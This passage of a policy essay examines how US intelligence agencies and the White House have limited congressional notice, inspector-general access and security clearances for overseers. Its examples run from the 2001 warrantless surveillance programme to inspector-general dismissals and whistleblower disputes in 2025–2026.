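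In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees, two of them lawyers, had improperly gained access to the committee's files or caused others to do so. A CIA lawyer had also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the committee's staff had committed a crime, a request that the inspector general found was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline.

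No court ruled on whether the search was illegal. The agency owned the computers used by the people whose job was to examine it, so it was able to watch them. In that respect, the search was a more worrying offence than failing to notify Congress.

### The programme Panetta disclosed

In June 2009 the CIA itself revealed a programme it had hidden from Congress for almost eight years. Leon Panetta, who had been director for four months, learned of it on 23 June. He cancelled it and told both intelligence committees the next day. Newspapers later reported that the CIA had planned to send small teams to kill al-Qaeda leaders, and that Vice President Cheney had told the agency not to inform Congress.

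Seven Democrats on the House committee wrote that, by Panetta's own account, senior CIA officials had concealed significant actions from Congress since 2001. Defenders of the agency replied that the programme had never gone beyond planning and some training, so there was nothing to report.

That defence is weak, because the duty to inform covers significant activities that officials merely anticipate. The CIA does consider many ideas that it never pursues, and the committees could not use a notice about every one. But a plan to kill people abroad that officials revived several times over eight years seems significant in any ordinary sense. The agency had decided for itself whether the plan was significant enough to report, and Congress learned of that decision only because a new director disagreed with it.

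### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Republican leaders in Congress heard beforehand, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, did not. The White House said it had made courtesy calls to leaders of both parties. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the administration said it had not told Congress in advance because members might leak the plan.

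Both disputes fell under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 rather than the rules on covert action, because they concerned military operations that the government openly acknowledged. The resolution requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours. The administration interpreted the first requirement loosely. The need for surprise is a good reason to tell very few people, but it does not explain why they should all come from one party.

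After both operations, members of Congress and their staff also briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, according to two unnamed people cited in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). Their account concerns her office, not every intelligence agency. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press.

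It is unclear whether these pauses broke the law, because their exact length and the content of the missing reports are not public. A leak might justify withholding a particular report under the "due regard" clause, but cutting off reports in general looks more like a punishment, which the statute does not provide for.

The dispute over elections is easier to judge. In 2025 Gabbard's office stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections, as Banco and Landay also reported. In July 2026 House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the acting director that the intelligence agencies were breaking several statutes. One of these requires a report on election security and foreign threats at least 180 days before a federal election, which put the deadline for the November midterms in early May. If the report had not arrived by then, officials had broken the law. The letter came from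 one party in an election year, but a fixed date is much harder to dispute than the word "timely" was in 1986. Jay Clayton, who became director in August, has resumed the briefings.

More evasions may soon come to light. Republicans controlled Congress during the first two years of President Donald Trump's second term and gave the intelligence agencies little scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Himes has announced investigations into retaliatory firings and staff cuts. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urged the new Congress to demand answers about what she regards as an assault on the agencies. She has a personal stake, as she has said that Trump's National Security Council fired her for being transgender. If the number of known evasions rises in 2027, the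 increase may be partly due to closer scrutiny.

### How well routine notice works

Some evidence suggests that officials usually inform Congress. In an October 1989 letter, the White House (1989) told the leaders of the intelligence committees that President George H.W. Bush expected to give prior notice of covert actions "in almost all instances". An undated version of the letter added that this had been his practice since he took office. Presidents have an interest in making such claims, but the committee leaders would have been able to tell if notices had never arrived.

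In 2013 Feinstein gave more detailed evidence about the CIA's drone strikes, which killed suspected terrorists in Pakistan and elsewhere. She said that her committee received key details shortly after every strike, and that its staff had held 35 monthly meetings to review the strikes. Committee leaders also knew about Osama bin Laden's suspected hiding place for months before American forces raided it in 2011, without the secret leaking. This counts against the view of officials who treat any notice to Congress as a likely leak.

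The Reagan administration told Congress about even the Contra programme at its start, in 1981. The Congressional Iran-Contra committees observed that the administration never hid its wish to help the rebels while the law allowed this help. The concealment began after Congress refused to pay for the war.

A high rate of compliance would be less reassuring than it sounds, because officials have much more reason to hide operations that the committees would try to stop than operations that the committees are likely to support. An agency could report 99 covert actions out of 100 and still defeat the purpose of the law if Congress would have objected to the one it hid.

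## Inspectors general and the right to see all records

Congress learns about most secret programmes from the agencies that run them, whereas an inspector general works inside the agency and can examine its files directly. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general very broad access to agency records on demand.

### What the Act guarantees

Title 5 of the U.S. Code now entitles inspectors general to "timely access to all records" their agency has about the programmes they oversee. They decide for themselves which investigations are "necessary or desirable". If the Defense Department auditor imagined earlier had worked for the inspector general, the law would have entitled her office to the files behind that odd budget line.

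Inspectors general can also issue subpoenas (orders to hand over documents) and ask a federal court to enforce them. They can subpoena a contractor but not the agency itself, because the Act requires them to use other means with federal agencies. If an official unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the agency, who may agree with the official.

Twice a year each inspector general sends the agency head a report, which the head must pass on to Congress within 30 days, with any comments. The head must pass on reports of particularly serious problems within seven days. Inspectors general also tell Congress when an agency has not finished acting on an audit's recommendations within a year. The Act does not let them publish classified information, so oversight of secret programmes depends heavily on what Congress does with their reports.

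### When an agency head can block an inquiry

The Secretary of Defense could still stop the auditor. The Act puts the department's inspector general under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for work that needs information on any of five subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- other Defense Department units' criminal investigations related to national security
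- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

Separate statutes give similar powers to the heads of the intelligence agencies. One section of the U.S. Code covers the CIA, and another, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, covers the official who oversees work under the Director of National Intelligence. Both allow the agency head to prohibit an inquiry ("may prohibit"), though their wording differs slightly.

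| Agency head | What the head may prohibit | When | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | "initiating, carrying out, or completing any audit or investigation" on the five subjects | "necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States" | The inspector general reports the block within 30 days, and the Secretary gives reasons within 30 days after that |
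| Director of the CIA | "initiating, carrying out, or completing any audit, inspection, or investigation" | "necessary to protect vital national security interests of the United States" | The Director gives reasons within seven days |
| Director of National Intelligence | "initiating, carrying out, or completing any investigation, inspection, audit, or review" | The same test as for the CIA | The Director gives reasons within seven days |

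The two intelligence directors are not limited to a list of subjects. Each director alone decides when the "vital" interests test applies, though it sounds stricter than the Secretary's test.

Agency heads' powers to block inspectors general have a reasonable purpose, since auditing an operation while it is under way means more people know about it. The danger is that agency heads will block inquiries into their own conduct. As a safeguard, they must give their reasons in writing to the members of Congress most likely to object.

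Under the law on the Intelligence Community inspector general, the fact that material is in a compartment also "shall not, in and of itself, provide a sufficient rationale for denying" access. The Director must discipline employees who refuse to cooperate, and can have them dismissed. An inspector general who has tried everything and still cannot get significant documents must tell the intelligence committees immediately. But these rights help only with programmes that the inspector general knows about, and officials at first kept some inspectors general out of the warrantless surveillance programme.

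### How "all records" came to mean less than all

Until 2010 the FBI generally gave the Justice Department's inspector general the records the office asked for. Then the FBI's lawyers decided that other laws restricted the office's access to three kinds of material: grand jury evidence, wiretapped conversations, and credit information obtained in national security cases. The FBI withheld records from several reviews, including a review of how it used national security letters, which allow it to demand records without a judge's approval. The department's leaders eventually ordered the FBI to release the records, on the grounds that the reviews would help them do their own jobs. The inspector general's access therefore depended on their permission, even though the Inspector General Act had given the office a right to the records.

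The FBI had some reason for caution, because unlawfully disclosing wiretap or grand jury evidence can bring penalties. In May 2014 the Justice Department's leaders referred the question to its Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. Before the office answered, Congress barred the department from spending money to deny its inspector general access to records.

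On 20 July 2015, the Justice Department's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) concluded that officials could share the three kinds of material in "many, but not all" of the inspector general's reviews. In the lawyers' view, neither a general right to "all records" nor the spending ban overrode specific laws that kept certain records confidential. The inspector general could have the material only where those laws already had a suitable exception.

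The exceptions mostly concerned law enforcement. For example, a department lawyer could share grand jury evidence if sharing it might help her carry out her own criminal law enforcement duties, including supervision. A review of how the FBI ran its wiretaps would probably qualify, but an audit of an office's spending might not. The inspector general's access to these records now depended partly on whether granting it would help the people under review.

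This legal reasoning was respectable, since courts often expect Congress to be explicit before they let a general law override an older secrecy rule. But Congress had already addressed the risk to sensitive investigations. The U.S. Code lets the Attorney General block the inspector general's work on subjects such as undercover operations and confidential sources, but Congress must be told. The FBI could delay a review by withholding the records under other laws, and nobody would have to report a formal block to Congress.

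Michael Horowitz, the inspector general, objected at once. His office said that the opinion "undermines the OIG's independence" (DOJ OIG, 2015). The council of federal inspectors general complained to Congress that the opinion "sharply curtails" his authority (CIGIE, 2015). Every inspector general relied on the same sentence of the Act, so other agencies could have copied the argument. Conservatives also criticised the opinion. Von Spakovsky and Seibler argued in *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General* that it would let officials evade investigations of their own misconduct.

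Congress passed a more explicit spending ban for the next fiscal year, and this time the Office of Legal Counsel accepted it. Its opinion *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* advised that the department "may (and must)" disregard the three confidentiality laws when giving records to the inspector general, but only until the fiscal year ended.

The Inspector General Empowerment Act became law on 16 December 2016 and made the change permanent. Inspectors general now have access to records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions them and limits their access. Those outside the Justice Department still need the Attorney General's approval to see grand jury evidence. The Attorney General has 15 days to decide and can refuse only on one of five grounds, such as a serious threat to national security. The Attorney General must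 explain any refusal to Congress.

The 2016 Act settled what "all records" means, but agency heads can still block inquiries on national security grounds. The Act makes an exception for statutes that expressly mention the inspector general, and the statutes that give agency heads this power do so.

### Urgent concerns

Inspectors general also provide a legal route by which intelligence employees can take secret complaints to Congress. The procedure for the Intelligence Community inspector general works as follows:

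1. An employee or contractor reports an "urgent concern". This can be a serious abuse or breach of the law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern. Disagreements about policy do not count.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and if it does, sends it to the Director of National Intelligence.
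3. The Director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the Director through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on how to make contact securely.

Courts cannot review what the inspector general or the Director does under this procedure. Both routes to Congress go through the Director, which is awkward when the complaint is about the Director or the President.

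In August 2019 a whistleblower complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire should have forwarded it to Congress by 2 September. Instead he consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, which advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the President's call to Zelensky was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

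Atkinson disagreed. On 9 September he wrote to the committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. After a public dispute and a subpoena, the committees received it on 25 September, about three weeks late. Without Atkinson's letter, they might not have known to demand it. The House impeached Trump that December, the Senate acquitted him, and in April 2020 he dismissed Atkinson.

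Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, later attacked Atkinson's handling of the complaint. Her office accused him of having "aggressively advanced" a false narrative in a press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). Even if his preliminary inquiry had flaws, the White House's record of the call confirmed that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Biden.

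In 2022, Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, and removed the requirement that the concern fall within the Director's own responsibilities. A Director in Maguire's position could no longer use the same legal advice to overrule the inspector general.

In May 2025 a whistleblower filed a complaint against Gabbard. It alleged that she had withheld access to classified information for political reasons, and the inspector general's office at first found that allegation not credible (Associated Press, 2026). The whistleblower could still go to the committees, but only after receiving security instructions from Gabbard, and the law sets no deadline for her to give them.

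The Gang of Eight were able to see the complaint on 2 February 2026, at least eight months after the whistleblower filed it. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reported that Christopher Fox, who had become inspector general in October, blamed the delay on the complaint's complexity, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her the instructions were outstanding. Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, reported that her office denied holding up the complaint. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, called the delay an attempt to "bury" the complaint.

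Fox's reasons explain some of the delay, though the shutdown began only in October. What happened next is harder to excuse. In a 24 February letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), Warner and Jim Himes told Gabbard they understood the whistleblower still had no instructions. By then she certainly knew the whistleblower needed them. Her office had also refused to show the Gang of Eight the full intelligence report behind the complaint, citing executive privilege, a President's right to keep certain communications confidential. The two Democrats called the refusal unprecedented.

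A deadline for the instructions would help. It would also help to let the inspector general issue them whenever a complaint concerns the Director, because the present rule lets the Director delay such a complaint by doing nothing.

### Removing the inspector general

A President can also get round an access guarantee by replacing the official who holds it. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings.

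When Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, the law already required him to give Congress 30 days' notice. As The Washington Times recounted, he gave little explanation beyond having lost confidence in them, so in 2022 Congress also required "detailed and case-specific reasons" for each removal. In 2025 Trump removed inspectors general without giving Congress any notice.

Eight of the 17 sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found Trump had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them. If she had, Trump could have given proper notice and removed them a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that the "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". Her ruling makes sense as a judgment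 about the harm to eight officials, but it does little for Congress, which lost its chance to ask, before they left, what they had been investigating.

Supporters of the dismissals argue that a President must be able to choose these officials, because voters hold him responsible for how the departments behave and it would be odd to make him keep investigators he does not trust. Florida filed a brief defending the dismissals, and so did Eric Soskin, who had just lost his own post as the Transportation Department's inspector general. Ronald Reagan had set a precedent in 1981 by dismissing all the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired some of them.

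The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in June 2026, when it ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Mayer Brown, in *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), expects the decision to apply to the heads of many other independent agencies. Caruso, in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), welcomed it because such officials could make policy and decide cases with "no meaningful check on their power".

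That complaint applies poorly to inspectors general, because they investigate and recommend but do not set their agency's policy. The law also let Trump remove any of them for any reason, as long as he gave it in writing. His supporters can reply that a President who may remove an official at will should not have to wait 30 days to do it. Reyes did not decide that constitutional question, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next stage of the case.

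The power to choose inspectors general matters because a replacement has the same right to see all records but may prefer not to use it. Government Executive (2026) reported in May that most of the inspectors general confirmed since the dismissals had previously worked in one of Trump's administrations, although his latest nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office.

Many posts have also stood empty. CREW, a group critical of Trump, counted 39 vacancies at the 2025 peak in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. The Senate confirmed five inspectors general in a single vote that December, including Platte Moring at the Defense Department, according to for250more's *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025*. In September 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* that the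 Commerce Department's acting inspector general had served past the legal time limit. It found the same violation at the Education Department.

Inspector general offices are producing fewer reports. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) cites a finding by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, that the average office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. Staff cuts would have reduced the number of reports under any leadership, so the fall does not prove that the new inspectors general are avoiding difficult subjects. The cancelled reports are more suspicious, because somebody had already decided those inquiries were worth starting.

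In early December 2026, three Senate committees considered replacement nominees for six more inspector general posts in a single week, including the one at the State Department, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

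## When the overseen agency controls who is cleared to oversee it

An inspector general may have a legal right to all of an agency's records, but she cannot read the secret ones until she is cleared. Often the agency she is inspecting, or the President, decides whether to clear her. Clearing her takes three separate decisions that are easily confused: that she is trustworthy, that she needs to know this particular secret, and that she may have access to its compartment, usually after signing a nondisclosure agreement.

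If Congress gave the Defense Department auditor a right to every file on a secret programme, officials could still block her without disputing that right. They could take a year over her background check, decide that her audit does not require the files, or leave her name off the compartment's list. Even the law that gives the DNFSB broad access to nuclear weapons sites makes an exception for people whom the Energy Department has not cleared.

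Leaving her off the list is probably the hardest of these refusals to challenge, because it doesn't imply any fault that she could disprove.

### The surveillance programme of 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without a court order, along with other activities that stayed secret for longer. This programme prompted Rockefeller's letter to Cheney. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from a special court for this kind of surveillance inside the United States. Bush renewed his authorisation about every 45 days, and the last one expired in February 2007.

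In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the programme. Five of them, from the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Alberto Gonzales, who had been Bush's White House counsel, told them that Bush wanted the programme to be a "close hold". Bush personally decided every request to give access to someone who was not helping to run it.

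People helping to run the programme were given access more easily. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, briefed 80 to 90 of them together on what Bush had authorised. He could admit operational staff himself, and eventually delegated this to the programme's manager, but he needed White House approval to admit a judge, a member of Congress or his own inspector general.

Until May 2003 the White House cleared only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI for the programme: John Ashcroft, the Attorney General; James Baker, whose office dealt with the surveillance court; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel. Yoo wrote the legal opinions supporting the programme. His superior, Jay Bybee, knew nothing about the programme and later learned of Yoo's role from the press.

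Ashcroft approved the first authorisation as to "form and legality" on the day he heard about the programme. Yoo did not finish an opinion directly addressing the programme until 2 November, about four weeks later. The law did not require Ashcroft's signature, but Gonzales said it would reassure the NSA and the companies helping it. He added that the signature would be useful, for "purely political considerations", if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme. Hayden did take the signature as assurance that the programme was lawful. The NSA was therefore relying partly on Ashcroft, who was relying on Yoo alone, and Yoo's colleagues could not check his work.

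Yoo's opinions had serious gaps. He argued that FISA could not restrict the President's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant to limit such surveillance even in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown*, a leading 1952 Supreme Court case on how the President and Congress share power. He described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover what the agency was doing. The Office of Legal Counsel normally has other lawyers review each opinion, but Yoo acknowledged in his first opinion that secrecy and haste had prevented this.

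### What happened when more lawyers got in

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose another Justice Department official, Patrick Philbin, to replace him as the programme's legal adviser. By August Philbin was raising concerns with Ashcroft. Jack Goldsmith succeeded Bybee that October, and Philbin had to persuade David Addington, Cheney's counsel, to give Goldsmith access to the programme. Philbin and Goldsmith both came to doubt that parts of it were legal. In January 2004, at Goldsmith's request, the White House gave access to James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, who agreed with them.

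In March, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, Comey was acting in his place and refused to support renewing some of the activities. On 10 March Gonzales and Andrew Card, the President's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the authorisation. Ashcroft did not sign it and told them that Comey was now the Attorney General. Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's certification instead. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, prepared to resign. On 17 March Bush decided to change or stop the activities that the department considered legally unsupported.

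This is unusually good evidence of the harm done by keeping overseers out. One lawyer had supported the programme for 19 months, while his successor raised concerns within about three. The newcomers may, however, have been more cautious than the people they replaced. Bybee might also have approved Yoo's opinions, since he called Yoo "articulate and brilliant". But even a less cautious lawyer could notice that an opinion describes the wrong activities.

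The Justice Department's inspector general found it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the department had relied on a single lawyer, and concluded that the White House's restrictions had undermined the department's ability to do its legal work. He also held Ashcroft responsible for recognising that the review needed more people. Ashcroft had asked the White House to admit his deputy and his chief of staff to the programme, without success. The inspector general could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed, because Ashcroft declined to be interviewed. In May 2004 Ashcroft wrote that he had been certifying the programme under a misimpression of what some of it involved.

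Restricted access weakened other checks too. The White House gave no terrorism prosecutors access to the programme until mid-2004, so the lawyers best able to judge whether defendants were entitled to evidence from it did not know it existed. Oversight staff in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also got access late.

### The NSA's own inspector general

Joel Brenner became the NSA's inspector general in April 2002. In *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*, he recalls that Hayden read him in four months later, when the programme had already been running for ten months. It had some supervision before then. The NSA's general counsel had known about it from the first day, and one of his lawyers had reviewed proposed targets and rejected some. But these lawyers also advised the people running the programme, which made them less independent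 than an inspector general.

The *NSA IG Report*, a March 2009 working draft from Brenner's office, gives the different explanations that the officials involved offered for the delay. The general counsel said that the President would not allow an earlier briefing. Hayden did not remember the exact reason, but thought an earlier briefing would have been inappropriate while nobody knew how long the programme would last. He did recall having to "make a case" to the White House in August 2002. Brenner suggested that officials may have been reluctant to admit either a newcomer or the acting inspector general before him to the programme.

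In February 2003, soon after Brenner was cleared, his office learned of violations that the NSA should have reported to its outside overseers but had not, because none of them had the clearance to read the report. Meanwhile, the agency stated in its quarterly reports that its director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what the reports described. Some employees had also broken the terms of Bush's authorisation without knowing it, because Addington would not let them see the terms.

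Brenner got both practices changed. From March 2003 Hayden gave key staff written instructions on what they could do, and the agency reported violations to the White House. By January 2007 Brenner's office had issued 12 formal reports and 14 notices of violations, and had found no intentional misuse. Admitting him to the programme plainly improved it. But the notices went to the President's counsel, whose office had been deciding which overseers to keep out.

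### The ethics inquiry of 2006

In January 2006, the month after the *New York Times* exposed part of the programme, Maurice Hinchey and three other members of the House asked the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, to look into the lawyers' role in it. The office opened an inquiry but closed it after learning on 9 May 2006 that its investigators would not get clearances for the programme. Its head, Marshall Jarrett, wrote to Hinchey that "without these clearances, we cannot investigate this matter".

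Hinchey called the refusal "absurd", according to Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006). Michael Shaheen, who led the office from 1975 to 1997, said his staff had never been refused a clearance.

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee defended the refusal in *House Report 109-528* (2006). They argued that the office's role was to investigate professional misconduct, not to judge the legality of a Defense Department programme, so its staff arguably had no need-to-know. They also noted that the Defense Department had directed members of Congress to the NSA's own inspector general. The committee recommended that the House reject Hinchey's request for documents about the refusal.

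The Republicans were partly right, since Hinchey had asked about the programme's overall legality as well as the lawyers' conduct. But the office existed to examine lawyers' conduct, and the NSA's inspector general could not discipline Justice Department lawyers.

The committee's Democrats complained that they could not tell whether the investigators lacked the right level of clearance or had it but were refused access to this programme. The second is more likely, because in July 2006 Gonzales, by then Attorney General, told the Senate that the President decided who had access for all non-operational purposes. Jarrett was therefore probably using "clearance" to mean access to the programme. If so, Bush controlled whether anyone could investigate the lawyers who had approved his programme. Gonzales also had a conflict of interest, because he had certified the disputed renewal in March 2004.

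The office eventually began reviewing the lawyers' first legal opinions, but had not finished by July 2009.

### Why courts rarely help

Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a naval base in Washington State, where the Navy refitted Trident submarines, because the Navy denied him a security clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The Court reasoned that deciding whether someone might reveal secrets requires a prediction, which is best left to the agency responsible for those secrets, and that the agency must have "broad discretion to determine who may have access".

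Courts have since extended the ruling. In *Ronnie Foote v. Ernest Moniz*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described an earlier case in which it had refused to review the Justice Department's findings that some job applicants were ineligible for clearances. The applicants had sued the department for discrimination.

Officials often cite *Egan* as proof that the President has unchecked power over access to secrets. Fisher (2009), a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, disagreed in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*. He pointed out that the case began as a dispute about what Congress had intended in a statute, and that the justices strayed from that question when they discussed the President's constitutional powers. Fisher's reading matters for overseers because it leaves Congress free to provide for review of decisions about access.

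The Navy had judged Egan a risk, but nobody suggested that the investigators of 2006 might leak anything, so refusing them clearance did not rest on the kind of prediction that the Supreme Court wanted to protect. An overseer could fairly argue that *Egan* should not cover such cases, but judges have tended to widen its rule.

### Overseers who need no clearance

Members of Congress and federal judges do not need security clearances. Voters have already chosen the members, and a President who could vet them could disqualify his own overseers. Congressional staff do need clearances, so the executive branch has some control over which experts can help a member understand what she hears.

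The exemption covers only trustworthiness. The White House still chose which members to brief on the surveillance programme, and Rockefeller could attend the briefings but could not consult his staff. Until January 2006 the White House also gave only the surveillance court's presiding judge access to the programme, first Royce Lamberth and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. Officials let Kollar-Kotelly read a short memorandum on the programme's legality but would not let her keep it to study. The Justice Department's inspector general found that restricting access to one judge had created avoidable problems with the court's workload.

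The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, has many cleared staff but has still struggled to get access to intelligence agencies. A GAO official testified in 2001 that the office had stopped actively auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the CIA was not giving it enough information. Aftergood (2006), in *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence*, quoted the office as saying that it had the authority to audit intelligence activities but "we lack the cooperation we need". It would do such audits only if one of the two intelligence committees asked.

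By March 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists, 1,000 of the GAO's 3,153 employees held Top Secret clearances, but only 73 were cleared for compartmented intelligence. That number may be low partly because the GAO had largely given up on this work and had little reason to seek more of these clearances. But the government had already judged nearly a third of the GAO's staff trustworthy enough for Top Secret information, so a shortage of trustworthy auditors can hardly explain the agencies' resistance. A better explanation is that the GAO works for all of Congress, and agencies prefer to answer to two committees they know.

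Senator Daniel Akaka introduced a bill in 2007 to reaffirm the GAO's authority, and every witness at a hearing in February 2008 wanted the GAO to do more intelligence oversight. The intelligence law of 2010 then required the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the agencies being overseen, to write the rules for the GAO's access. His 2011 directive told agencies not to refuse the GAO categorically, but generally kept core work, such as collection operations and analysis, out of its reviews.

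### The case for executive control

Someone has to control who has access, because each extra person could leak. An agency that knows exactly who has access can also investigate a leak more easily. If each overseer could admit its own staff, no one would be responsible for the total number of people with access. The surveillance programme had a tightly controlled list and stayed out of the newspapers for four years.

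Outside oversight can also slow an operation down. When the interception of foreign targets' communications came under the surveillance court's authority in January 2007, the number of phone numbers and addresses the NSA was monitoring fell from 11,000 to 3,000. The NSA blamed much of this on paperwork. The drop resulted from having to meet the court's legal requirements, and merely telling more judges or lawyers about the programme would not have caused it.

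As with narrow notice to Congress, the fear of leaks is a weak reason to keep out a few lawyers and inspectors when dozens of operational staff already know about the programme. The restrictions also made the programme less useful to the people it was meant to help. CIA officials told their inspector general that the agency had at first given access to too many senior managers and too few of the analysts who could have used the intelligence.

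Having one accountable owner helps less if he does not hear about problems. When Comey spoke to Bush on 12 March 2004, he got the impression that the President had not been fully informed of the Justice Department's legal concerns. Comey told him that White House staff had known about them "for weeks".

### Ways to weaken that control

Having a different agency carry out the background check stops the overseen agency from rejecting an unwelcome investigator as untrustworthy or delaying her paperwork. It would have done little to help the GAO, whose staff already had plenty of clearances, or Brenner, whom the White House delayed for a different reason. Giving overseers access because of the office they hold removes the background check, but Kollar-Kotelly's experience suggests that this, too, still leaves the agency in control of what they see.

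A law can instead list the posts whose holders must be told. The covert action statute does this for the Gang of Eight, so a President cannot brief a friendlier member in place of a hostile committee chair. But the list does not guarantee a fair briefing. On 10 March 2004, hours before the hospital visit, the White House told the eight leaders about its dispute with the Justice Department but invited nobody from the department to explain its side. Gonzales later testified that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue. Nancy Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, denied this.

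A list of posts whose holders had to be admitted would probably have worked better inside the executive branch. If the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, the Deputy Attorney General and the NSA's inspector general had been entitled to admission from the start, three more people would have known about the programme, all with jobs that required them to check work like Yoo's or the NSA's. Instead, Philbin and Goldsmith had to negotiate the admission of each new lawyer.

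Deadlines help once Congress knows what to ask about. The 2008 law gave the five inspectors general a year to report and required the Director of National Intelligence to process any clearances they needed as quickly as possible. They interviewed about 200 people and published their unclassified report on 10 July 2009, exactly a year after the law took effect and more than two years after the programme had ended. Ashcroft, Yoo, Addington, Card and George Tenet, the former CIA director, either declined to be interviewed or did not reply, so the inspectors general never found out how Yoo had come to be the programme's only lawyer at the Office of Legal Counsel.

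## Who decides what an overseer needs to see: Energy Department Order 140.1

After an inspector gets her clearance, someone still has to decide which files, buildings and meetings her work requires. At American nuclear weapons sites, the law gives that decision to the overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). In May 2018 the Energy Department, which owns the sites, issued an internal order that gave the decision to its own officials. Congress overruled the order 19 months later.

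### What the Board can and cannot do

At these sites the Energy Department and its contractors assemble nuclear weapons, process plutonium and store radioactive waste. The department also regulates itself, setting and enforcing the safety rules for this work. In September 1988 Congress created the Board to give the Secretary of Energy independent advice on protecting public health and safety. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), no other government agency provides independent technical oversight of safety at the sites. The Board had about 90 staff to cover more than 150 facilities.

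Under the law reproduced in the DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2021), the Board has five members, all civilian experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to one political party, and none may work for the department or have a significant financial tie to it or its contractors. The Board may:

- review the department's safety standards and how well each site follows them
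- investigate any event or practice that "the Board determines" has harmed public health and safety, or may do so
- examine the design of a new facility before construction starts
- station its own inspectors at the sites
- subpoena evidence and require the Secretary to report to it
- recommend changes to the Secretary

It cannot set safety rules, fine anyone or halt dangerous work. Even its review of a new building's design may not delay construction.

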